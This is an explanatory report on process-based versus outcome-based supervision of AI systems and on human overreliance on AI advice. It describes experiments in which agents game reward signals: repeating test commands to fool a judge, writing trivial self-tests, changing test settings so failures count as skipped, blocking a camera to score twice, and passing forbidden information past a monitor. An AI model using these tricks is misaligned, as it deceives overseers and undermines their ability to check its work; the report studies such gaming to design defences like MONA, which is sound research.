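The lower bound also assumes that the learner has only the outcomes to learn from, but a pretrained language model can often detect a wrong step from its text.

### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

Fan and colleagues used this ability. They gave a language model a problem and someone else's solution, and asked it to reason about the solution, label each step right or wrong, and give a verdict on the whole. The model earned 1 point if the verdict was right and 0 otherwise, whatever its step labels.

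Training on only about 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. It outscored a 72-billion-parameter process reward model trained on step labels (78.3) and GPT-5.4-Instruct prompted to grade (79.4), but not OpenAI's o1-mini (87.9). The written reasoning was essential. After one pass through the training data, a version that reasoned first had gained 13.9 points, while one that gave labels immediately had gained 0.7.

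The researchers explain the result with an inequality. Let Z be the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D whether the solution is correct, R what the model has worked out before it starts to write, and P the share of its verdicts that are wrong. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(P) − H(D | Y, R).

The left side is the information the reasoning must contain about the steps. The right side is the initial uncertainty about the verdict, minus an allowance for the grader's errors, minus the uncertainty that would remain given every step label. Suppose half the solutions are correct and the grader can't tell which at first glance, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If 10% of its verdicts are wrong, the allowance is 0.47 bits. In maths, the step labels nearly determine the verdict, so perhaps 0.1 bits remain, and the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If 0.6 bits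 remained, the bound would be negative and guarantee nothing.

Agents' work is closer to the second case, because an agent can fail by leaving something out without taking any clearly wrong step. The gains there were smaller. After training on such tasks, the same 4-billion-parameter model found the first error in 49.1% of agent trajectories, up from 43.7%.

Two other results limit the claim. One older 7-billion-parameter model kept improving its verdicts while its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined, which suggests that it had found a shortcut to the verdict. Better fault-finding also hardly helped the 4-billion-parameter model pick the best of eight solutions, since its accuracy was 72.8% before training and 73.3% after. Fan and colleagues trained graders, so their results don't show that a solver trained on outcomes will write sounder steps.

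### Checking steps by program

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, trained solvers and scored their reasoning steps without a human or a model as judge. They chose chess because a strong engine can supply the facts. The models first learned to write their analysis in a fixed format, with sentences such as "Black's win rate is about 87.03%", so that a program could extract each claim and check it against the rules or the engine's evaluation. The researchers rewarded one group of models only for the quality of the chosen move, and another group for true claims as well.

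| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in claimed win rates | Final move agrees with own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, move reward | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, move and claim rewards | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| Llama-8B, format only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| Llama-8B, move reward | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| Llama-8B, move and claim rewards | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

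Training on moves alone improved play but made the explanations worse. After this training, the Llama model chose a move that contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions. Rewarding true claims reversed this without weakening play.

On GSM8K, a 0.6-billion-parameter model showed much the same pattern. It answered 76.0% of problems correctly with the outcome reward alone and 76.3% when step checks were added. The step checks raised the share of correct calculations in its solutions from 65.8% to 90.5%, and the share of final answers that matched the reasoning from 62.1% to 88.9%. The paper's table shows that outcome training alone slightly improved the arithmetic, from 63.8% of calculations correct to 65.8%, although the abstract says the training damaged it. Outcome training did lower the share of final answers that matched the reasoning, from 82.1% to 62.1%.

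The step checks rewarded roughly what the researchers then measured, so some improvement was unsurprising. The improvement is still useful because the program compares each claim with a known fact, and the easiest way to pass the check is usually to write something true. But the Llama model played equally well whether its analysis supported its moves 31% of the time or 98%, so its choice of move may not have depended much on the analysis it wrote. Uesato and colleagues had warned that a model's written steps may not represent its internal reasoning, and that concern remains even when the steps are accurate.

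### Performing for the grader

A solver trained on a learned grader's scores can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) combined a process reward model's step scores into a single score for each solution and trained a solver to maximise it. The scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat, partly because the grader was less reliable on harder problems, where it gave many correct solutions low scores.

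Their remedy is to use step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails, and otherwise to use the check of the final answer. Step scores are needed often, because before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one dataset and 82.9% in a harder one. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, compared with the average for the group.

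Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all of these sums for a problem doesn't affect training. But a longer solution can get a larger sum even when its steps are worse. If step scores run from 0 to 1, the first step of a failed solution with four good steps at 0.9 gets 3.6, while the first step of a failed solution with ten mediocre steps at 0.5 gets 5. Subtracting the group average from both still leaves the second one higher.

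Agents can also satisfy a step grader with empty actions. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), an agent first divides a programming task into stages, each with a goal. Code checks some of these goals, and a language model judges the rest. The whole task earns 1 point for success and −1 for failure. Each stage then adds points if its goal was met and subtracts them if not, 0.5 in a successful attempt and 0.2 in a failed one. A success with a failed stage therefore scores 0.5, well above the −0.8 for a failure with a completed stage.

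The agents gamed the stage goals anyway. If a goal required repeated attempts at a fix, an agent could mislead the judge by running the same test command several times. Others printed pointless messages or reread the same files. The small weight on stages gives less protection than it appears to, because normalisation magnifies small differences in score, as it does small differences in length. Suppose all eight attempts fail and half of them complete a stage. Those that complete it score −0.8 and the rest score −1.2, and dividing by the spread turns these into advantages of +1 and −1 for the steps in that stage. The method uses stage rewards only in groups where every attempt fails or at least 75% succeed, where the result has the least influence.

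Wang and colleagues countered this with simple programs that detect repeated commands and commands that do nothing. The programs can only subtract points, so an agent can't earn points by trying to satisfy them. After 30 training steps with these penalties, a 9-billion-parameter model solved 56.0% of the tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software bugs. Without the penalties, it solved 49.4%, and its repeated commands increased by 66.8% compared with the model before training.

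This is the closest test here of program checks against a model judge, but it compares a judge alone with a judge backed by programs. It also doesn't show that the gamed stage rewards were useless. The untrained model had solved 44.0%, and in the same setting a model trained only on results improved for 15 steps, then fell back to about its starting level by step 20.

In *GRACE-DS*, Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026) studied agents that analyse tables of data. Their process reward combines predictive performance (55%), the quality of the plan (15%) and the quality of the code and working habits (30%). A separate hidden test measures how good the finished model is. The researchers kept the exact checks secret, partly because an agent that knew them could, for example, earn credit for inspecting the data by counting the missing values and then do nothing about them.

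They then told some agents, without training them, to maximise the process reward. The instruction hardly raised the reward and slightly lowered quality on the hidden test. These agents scored 0.003 points higher on the reward and 0.050 points lower on quality than agents that used the same workflow but were told only to do the task. When the prompt also disclosed the public criteria, the agents scored 0.014 points higher on the reward and 0.039 points lower on quality.

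Among the main ways of organising the work, letting agents work without fixed stages earned the highest process reward (0.647) but had the lowest quality on the hidden test (0.527). Quality was low mostly because only 69.2% of attempts ended in a valid submission and a missing result counted as zero, so an agent can evidently earn credit for diligent steps and still fail to submit a valid result. The attempts that did produce a result scored 0.762, close to the best.

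Penalising unwanted content in a model's visible reasoning can also teach the model to hide it.

### What step feedback adds

The case for scoring steps is strongest when someone needs the steps themselves. A student needs a correct explanation as well as a correct answer, and an auditor needs an accurate record of why an agent acted. The chess models show that training on results can ruin explanations even as the results improve, and that checking claims against facts can prevent this.

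The case that step feedback produces more correct answers is weaker. Step feedback clearly helped Lightman and colleagues choose among finished solutions. But in training experiments by Uesato et al. and Kim et al., solvers' answers were about equally accurate with either kind of feedback. Graders can also learn to find wrong steps in maths without anyone labelling the steps. Step feedback isn't inherently harder to game, either. A solver can repeat a test if the judge accepts the repeat as a fresh attempt, just as it can fake a repair if the test suite is weak.

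Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks in which bad steps tend to spoil the result. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of feedback to diverge more in other fields, and give the example of an assistant that gets higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users. An outcome reward would then favour manipulation, and a learner that better identified which steps raised its ratings would manipulate users more.

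## Judging actions before their results are known

During training, an assistant gains from manipulating its users only if their later satisfaction ratings count towards its reward. A stricter kind of process supervision leaves those ratings out. An overseer, either a person or another model, scores each action by how promising it looks in advance, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the score.

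### Trusting a method without seeing results

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argue for supervising process in an essay for Ought, a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. They describe two extremes in how developers can build a machine-learning system. A purely process-based system divides a task into parts that people can understand, and people supervise the reasoning steps directly. A purely outcome-based one adjusts all its parts together to improve the final result. Stuhlmüller and Byun want people to be able to trust AI systems for the same reason that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work. The engineers had no results from very similar telescopes, but they understood the plan and the modules well.

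They expect most systems to fall between outcome-based and process-based. For example, an outcome-based business adviser would learn from actual returns, which favours decisions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser would imitate decisions that a supervisor, helped by AI tools, judged good beforehand. An intermediate adviser would do the same, but use predicted returns to choose between options that look about equally good.

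One argument for judging actions before their results are known is that some tasks have no usable results. Nobody can wait 30 years to train on a forecast's grade, but a system can quickly learn from results how to keep people watching videos. If AI learns only from results, it will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, and policy and long-range planning will lag behind. Another argument is that a sufficiently capable system trained on results will eventually game the measurements, for example by tampering with sensors, if that is easier than doing the job.

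Stuhlmüller and Byun worried that developers would find outcome-based training hard to give up. Adjusting all the parts of a system together nearly always improves any single metric, but the parts then lose their separate meanings. They suggested that a process-based system could resist this by having one component reject changes that would blur another component's role. A reader objected that maintainers under pressure to improve results would have little reason to build in such a safeguard.

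### Scoring one action at a time

A training method from Google DeepMind makes the idea more precise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine "myopic optimization", which considers only the current action, with "non-myopic approval", in which the overseer looks ahead. Training works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task, and the algorithm divides the record into single actions.
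2. For each action, the overseer estimates how useful it will be for the rest of the task, without checking what it led to.
3. The algorithm treats each action as a complete attempt and reinforces it according to this estimate, plus any reward the action earned immediately.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action aᵢ in situation sᵢ should maximise the average of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

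up to the end of the attempt, where γ is the discount factor. Under MONA, it should maximise

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. Setting γ to 0 in the first formula leaves only the immediate reward. An agent trained on that alone would struggle with any task whose benefits come later, so the approval term supplies the foresight.

The overseer can put a lot of work into an estimate. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025) suggest asking the agent to explain its action, or spending thousands of hours researching the likely consequences. But the overseer must not score the action by what happened after the agent took it.

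### A move that pays off later

Suppose the billing-repair agent takes two actions. It first either reproduces the double charge or changes a setting so that the test program records failed checks as "skipped". It then writes a patch and earns a score from the tests. The score averages 0.6 if the agent reproduced the bug and is always 1.0 if it changed the setting. The overseer doesn't realise what the setting does, but sees less use in changing it than in reproducing the bug, and so gives the change slightly lower approval.

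| First action | Approval | Later patch score | Ordinary total (γ = 1) | MONA score for first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Change the setting | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training favours changing the setting, because doing so loses only 0.1 points on the first action and gains 0.4 on the patch. MONA favours reproducing the bug, because the overseer only has to find the setting change a little less useful than that. Ordinary training would do the same only if the overseer scored the change below 0.1, which would probably require noticing that something was badly wrong.

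The overseer's scores are the same under both methods. Grading each step, as a process reward model does, therefore isn't enough to prevent the trick if early steps also earn credit for later scores. In the discussion below the post, Shah described the paper's main focus as "don't propagate rewards backwards in time". Uesato and colleagues had already avoided propagating rewards backwards when they trained a solver with a process reward model.

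David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, explained in an interview (Filan's *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, 2025) that some researchers used "process supervision" to mean what MONA does, but the term now usually means step-level feedback of any kind. He also pointed out that training chatbots on human preferences is already close to MONA, because it typically optimises one response at a time.

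Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of the result using causal diagrams. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect its reward through that thing. In ordinary training, the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, but under MONA this incentive is limited to the current situation, the immediate reward and the approval. Because approval is included, the agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

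### An agent that writes its own tests

The first experiment concerns delegated oversight, in which people rely on an agent to help check its own work. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but its instructions didn't mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The reward for the program was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 points per character. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. Because the model was already good at such problems, the prompts told it to be a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

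The researchers trained the model ten times with each method, using the same rewards. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. In Lindner's example, the tests for a counting problem use an empty list, so a program that always returns 0 passes them. These agents earned high rewards in training but did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA agents earned lower rewards in training but did better on the thorough tests.

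Ordinary training created a strong incentive for trivial tests, even apart from their higher pass rate, because they allow very short programs. Shortening the program from 300 characters to 100 raised the reward by 0.4 points, while a perfect rating for the tests added only 0.1.

The length penalty also discouraged the agent from writing a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. MONA doesn't prevent this, because the agent can do it in a single step.

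Filan asked why the MONA agents didn't also write trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner replied that the first step's reward gave them no reason to, and that the model rating the tests probably rated thorough ones slightly higher. The researchers didn't try a version that rewarded correctness alone. The result may therefore depend on a slight bias toward thoroughness that nobody had asked for, although Lindner considers this a realistic model of a human overseer who can't fully judge the tests but finds trivial ones odd.

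In another two-step task, ordinary training produced an agent that passed forbidden information to its later self without alerting a monitor, and MONA didn't.

### An agent that can block a camera

The sensor-tampering experiment used a game on a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera ended the attempt when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 points for each move that didn't put a box in the hole. With a limit of 50 moves, this time charge could never exceed half a point, so the second box was always worth the extra moves.

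To simulate an overseer, the researchers worked out the best policy for a corrected reward that subtracted a point for the second box. They based approval for each action on the expected reward from following this policy afterwards. The simulated overseer therefore had an exact measure of what the designers wanted, which real overseers often won't have. The researchers also added random noise to represent less reliable judgement.

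The experiment varied how many future moves training took into account. With accurate approval and a horizon of one move, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. When approval was noisy, the agent with a one-move horizon did worse, but some intermediate horizons still gave good performance without tampering. Agents with no approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task. In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons remained safe, but a designer would rarely know in advance how many moves a trick takes.

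Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the game. Two of the three trained in the ordinary way learned to block the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data they released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA might have worked just by making the agent less likely to discover the trick. To check this, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent stopped doing this in about as many training steps as a new agent needed to learn the intended behaviour.

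### What the overseer fails to foresee

A set-up move can still earn approval if it looks useful for some other reason. Filan points out that the risk depends on how much the overseer understands. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high final score has no reason to give extra approval, and one who foresees the score and understands the trick will disapprove. The risk arises when the overseer can tell that the score will be high but not why. In the billing example, the overseer might predict that changing the setting will make the tests pass and assume it fixes a fault in the test program. If this raises approval from 0.4 to 0.7, MONA favours the change too.

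Lindner thinks that a person who imagines an action's consequences and can predict the result will usually notice how it comes about. Filan's counterexample is an agent that hands the job to another optimiser, such as a computer program or a company. The overseer might correctly expect the optimiser to hit its target without being able to predict how. Lindner agreed that approval rules have to avoid such cases and said there was no general solution.

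If a step is a whole day's work, an agent can set up and carry out an elaborate trick within it, and MONA offers no protection against this. Lindner suggests using the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For a research agent, this might mean judging its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

### What makes it safe, and what it costs

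Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, examined Holden Karnofsky's earlier version of the idea. Byrnes first assumed that its safety came from the readable list of steps, and objected that each step results from thinking that nobody can see. After a long exchange with Karnofsky, Byrnes concluded that the safety comes from three other features, so the thinking could last five hours and be completely unreadable. The AI has no contact with the outside world while it thinks, auditors judge some of its proposed steps before anyone carries them out, and training changes only the thinking that led to the step being judged.

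MONA's experiments partly support this account. Both kinds of agent received the same feedback and differed only in how far back rewards were credited to earlier actions. Limiting this credit was enough to remove the tricks. The experiments didn't test long periods of hidden thinking.

Byrnes accepts that the method would stop training from reinforcing small, unnoticed attempts to gain power. But an AI could still develop long-term goals of its own. Predicting later events helps an AI predict what an auditor will approve, and an AI that learns to do this may come to care about those events. Its goals could agree with the auditor's judgements throughout training but diverge from them in a new situation. Karnofsky thought this was noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended results. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the incentive that training would otherwise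 provide, not that it solves this problem.

Byrnes's main objection is that the agent would be much less capable. Suppose an AI is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This could be an excellent question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project may not be able to tell it from a thousand similar questions that would achieve nothing. The AI is only trying to propose a step that the auditor will like, not to make the project succeed. Likewise, if the AI asks to buy a $225 document on laser safety because it is unsure of the rules, the auditor can't tell whether it really is unsure. Byrnes suggests that the loss of capability is "potentially infinite", meaning that such an AI might never achieve anything significant. The argument assumes that advanced AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does, and Byrnes warns that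 the conclusion may not apply to language models. In 2025, in a discussion of *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes still ruled out MONA mainly because of the loss of capability.

One reply is that recognising a good idea is easier than having one. Lindner often sees research proposals that are clearly worth pursuing, but would not have thought of them. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after each action, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert. The agent chooses the best action at each step, assuming the expert will take over afterwards, so it can do better than by copying the expert. However, the theorem measures success by the designer's reward. If that reward has a loophole that the expert would exploit, the approval score will favour exploiting it too.

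Shah argued that an overseer's mistakes needn't ruin a simple task. When an agent is booking a restaurant table, the overseer might wrongly approve a click on the menu, but can then approve going back. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

It is unclear how much ability an agent trained with MONA would lose on harder tasks. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled expert observers at first but turned out to be brilliant. They think it would have been difficult or impossible for an agent trained with MONA to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, disagrees in part, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it. Filan proposed training a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement for approval, then measuring how far the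 program surpassed the amateur. This would be a useful test because Go's reliable final score would make any loss of ability easy to measure.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They think developers can still detect and fix most cheating, and that the method will be worth its drawbacks only when developers no longer can.

### How results get back in

The more an approval score depends on what the agent achieves, the more MONA resembles ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to set approval, listed here roughly from safest to least safe.

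| How the overseer sets approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts whether it would help the agent finish the task | Depends on the overseer's foresight |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a market where traders bet on the result | Traders may foresee a successful trick without revealing it |
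| Finishes the task personally and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Tricks that work in the simulator earn approval |
| Lets the agent finish the real task | Equivalent to ordinary training |

In the task with the monitor, the researchers tested an approval score based on results. After the agent's first action, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the copy's result became the approval score. The agent learned to influence the copy through what it wrote, and the trick that MONA had prevented came back.

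Small exceptions to judging actions before their results are known may be harmless. For agents that use computers, Shah would show the overseer the screen right after each action, which would prevent many simple mistakes.

Designers can also let results influence the rewards by accident. Suppose a company trains its repair agent with MONA, finds that too few patches pass the tests, and looks for habits that the successful attempts share. If many of them changed the test setting, the company might conclude that this is good preparation and score it higher. The next round of training would then reward the trick, even though the overseer still scores every action before its results are known. Results influence the agent much more slowly this way than in ordinary training, because the designers make a few revisions instead of millions of automatic updates, and they can ask why a habit helps before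 rewarding it. But the pressure to improve results, which Stuhlmüller and Byun described, would also push designers to keep revising.

Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera game with a learned one. One classifier estimated the chance that an action came from an attempt in which the agent behaved as intended, and another estimated the chance that it came from an attempt in which the agent blocked the camera. The approval score was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

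As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so this is weak evidence of safety. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a capable agent or bring the cheating back. The second classifier also needs training examples of camera-blocking, so this version works only for tricks the designers can already recognise.

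## How operators respond to pay and accountability

A developer reviewing an AI agent's patch is in much the same position as MONA's overseer, since both have to judge a proposal before they know its results. But reading a patch properly takes effort, and the developer has other work to do and a wage to earn. Whether the effort is worthwhile for the developer depends partly on what the employer rewards.

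### When accepting advice pays better than checking it

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, analyse an operator who can either accept an AI's advice or solve the problem alone. A correct decision earns γ and a wrong one costs β, whichever option the operator chooses. Solving the problem also takes effort, which is worth λ to the operator. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the operator with probability P_H, the options are worth on average

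accept: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

solve: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ.

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose the operator is right 80% of the time when solving the task alone, values that effort at 1 penny, and earns 6 pence for a correct decision and nothing for a wrong one. Solving the task is worth 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 3.8 pence on average. Accepting advice that is 63.3% likely to be right is worth the same, so the operator does best to accept any advice more reliable than that, even when their own answer would be more likely to be right.

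| At stake per decision (γ + β) | Operator accepts advice at least this likely to be right |
|---|---|
| 2 pence | 30% |
| 6 pence | 63% |
| 20 pence | 75% |
| £1 | 79% |

Overreliance means accepting advice that is worse than one's own judgement. In this model it occurs even though the operator trusts the AI exactly as much as it deserves, so it need not come from misplaced trust or laziness, as people often assume. Accepting such advice can be worthwhile because it saves effort, but it becomes a problem when the employer has more at stake than the operator. If a wrong decision costs the company £10, the same formula with the company's stakes gives a threshold of 79.9%, and the company would want the operator to reject all the advice between 63% and 79.9%.

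In the formula, rewarding a correct decision has the same effect as penalizing a wrong one by the same amount. Neither can raise the threshold above the operator's own accuracy, so tying pay to accuracy gives operators less reason to check the AI as it improves.

### Paying people to solve problems themselves

Holstein and colleagues propose an extra bonus, θ, for a correct answer that the operator reached without accepting the advice. The condition for accepting becomes

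P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ)/(γ + β).

The bonus exactly offsets the effort when θ = λ/P_H, which is 1.25 pence in the example. A larger bonus overcompensates for the effort. If the employer splits the 6 pence into 3 for a correct answer and 3 more for reaching it alone, solving is worth 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 3.8 pence, while accepting advice that is certain to be right is worth only 3, so the operator should never accept advice.

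They tested this with 180 people recruited online, 60 under each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or went to another screen and picked one of 16 labels. The researchers chose ten photographs on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten that favoured the AI and ten that favoured people. Every scheme capped earnings at £1.80.

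| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for a correct answer without accepting | None | 3p | 6p if the AI's confidence was below 50%, otherwise none |
| Advice accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses reduced the rate at which people accepted advice by more than 1.3 standard deviations, a large difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

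The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Accuracy under the targeted and flat bonuses differed from accuracy under standard pay by only about a tenth of a standard deviation each, though the paper presents the targeted bonus as an improvement and the flat bonus as harmful. With 60 people per group, that difference normally gives a t-statistic of about 0.5, far too small to rule out chance. The paper reports t-statistics of 5.0 and −6.0, so its weighted test seems to have treated the data as if there were many more participants. Its most encouraging result, a rise from 49.9% to 57.3% under the targeted bonus on the photographs that favoured people, is also too small to rule out chance. The rise is a quarter of a standard deviation, which gives a t-statistic of about 1.4.

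People under standard pay were already fairly selective. They accepted 73.4% of the advice on photographs that favoured the AI and 22.1% on those that favoured people. The flat bonus lowered these rates to 29.7% and 15.4%, so most of the advice it led people to refuse was good. The targeted bonus did less damage, lowering the rates to 52.3% and 13.1%.

Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 16.3 correct answers per person under standard pay, 17.0 under the flat bonus and 15.4 under the targeted bonus. An employer who cares about the volume of correct work might therefore prefer the flat bonus, even though it had the lowest accuracy. However, the only clear difference in the number of photographs completed was between the two bonus groups. Participants also found the targeted bonus more mentally demanding.

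### Collecting the bonus with the AI's answer

An operator can decline the advice, enter the same answer anyway, and earn the bonus without doing any independent work. On average, this earns θ × P_AI more than accepting the advice, where θ is the bonus and P_AI is the probability that the advice is right. With a flat bonus of 3 pence and advice that is 90% likely to be right, copying earns an extra 2.7 pence on average and takes a few more clicks.

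Participants declined the AI's advice and then gave its answer anyway at a rate of 45.4% under the flat bonus, 31.8% under the targeted bonus, and 17.3% under standard pay. Some of these matches were honest agreement. Participants under standard pay still matched the AI fairly often with no bonus to collect, and a bonus that leads people to attempt more of the photographs the AI gets right will also produce more honest matches. But some participants said they had chosen to "solve" photographs when they already agreed with the AI, so that they would be paid extra.

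The flat bonus was also more generous than Holstein and colleagues had intended. They assumed that solving a photograph takes 20 seconds, so a solver would finish only 15, and they set the bonus so that always solving would earn the same as always accepting the advice. People under the flat bonus declined most of the advice but still finished about 27 photographs, at roughly 11 seconds each. At 50% accuracy, solving 27 photographs earns 81 pence, while accepting the advice on all 30 earns 45. Copying the advice may explain part of the speed, since it is faster than studying a distorted picture.

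The targeted bonus gave less opportunity for copying because it applied only when the AI's answer was probably wrong. But it requires an AI whose stated confidence is accurate, and an employer would need to check that accuracy before basing pay on the AI's confidence.

### Higher stakes or easier checks

The rule implies that an employer can also reduce overreliance by raising the amount at stake or making checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested both methods with mazes. Participants had to say which exit a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI. The researchers measured overreliance as how often participants agreed with the AI when it was wrong.

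In the bonus experiment, 114 people solved difficult mazes for $0.01 per correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. Half the participants saw only the AI's answer, and the rest also saw its route drawn on the maze, so they could check whether it crossed a wall. Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus (estimated difference 0.93, 95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). If this estimate is on the log-odds scale, as the form of the results suggests, the smaller bonus made the odds of accepting a wrong answer about 2.5 times as high, for example accepting 50% of wrong answers instead of 28%.

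The route had a larger effect than the bonus, at 2.47 on the same scale, even though the bonus had increased fiftyfold. Each person also experienced both bonuses, which probably made the $0.50 feel more generous than it would have to someone who earned it throughout.

In another of the experiments, the display turned the AI's route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. The sample is tiny, and real AI systems can't highlight their own mistakes so reliably. But the result fits the rule, because an operator who can see an error at a glance saves almost no effort by accepting it.

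Holstein and colleagues note that employers can rarely observe how much effort a decision takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated something close to it. They offered people 100 credits to solve a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits to solve it with an explanation as well, and adjusted the lower offer until people were roughly indifferent. People gave up about 19 more credits for a route drawn on the maze than for one written out as "left, left, up". At the experiment's exchange rate, the clearer explanation was worth about 2 cents more per maze, which matters when a correct answer pays only a few cents.

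### Working against the clock

A time limit raises the cost of checking because time spent on one decision can't be spent on the next. Suppose that, under Holstein and colleagues' standard pay, an operator could accept the advice on another photograph in the time it takes to solve one. If that advice is 50% accurate, accepting it would earn 3 pence on average. With 6 pence at stake, the lost time alone lowers the threshold for accepting advice by 3/6, or 50 percentage points, so an operator who is right 90% of the time should accept advice that is only 40% likely to be right. If no further work is waiting, the 10 seconds spent solving a photograph might cost the operator nothing.

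Everyone in that experiment had the same five minutes, so it can't show how much the time limit affected the results. Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, varied the time for each decision and found that people with more time were more willing to depart from an AI's wrong predictions. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used logic puzzles and found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI assistance were useful. People who tended to overrely on AI also used the assistance differently from others, so a deadline probably won't affect all operators alike.

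Explanations don't help someone who has no time to read them. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study of clinicians who didn't have time for an explanation of each patient's prediction and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. This is a sensible way to save effort, since one check covers many decisions. But validation shows only how often the tool is right in general, so a doctor can't use it to tell whether the prediction for a particular patient is wrong.

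Slowing operators down can make them rely less on an AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they relied on an AI, such as making them wait for its advice. People accepted fewer wrong answers but, according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, also fewer correct ones. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which suggests that operators will often switch off a delay if they can.

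A mandatory wait removes the time a developer would save by accepting a patch without reading it. If the patch has to stay open for ten minutes anyway, reading it takes no extra time. But reading still takes attention, and the developer can spend the ten minutes answering email instead.

### When a fine becomes a price

Employers can also charge people for careless work, but this can backfire. The best-known evidence comes from parents collecting their children from day care. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four made no change. Late arrivals at the six centres rose over the following weeks to about twice their earlier level, and did not fall back when the centres dropped the fine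 at the start of week 17.

The title gives one explanation. Before the fine, parents who came late were imposing on a teacher who had to stay behind, and many felt that they shouldn't. Afterwards, they were paying for extra childcare, at a price that was low compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. The distinction between a charge and a hard limit applies here too, but in this case the charge replaced a limit that parents had imposed on themselves.

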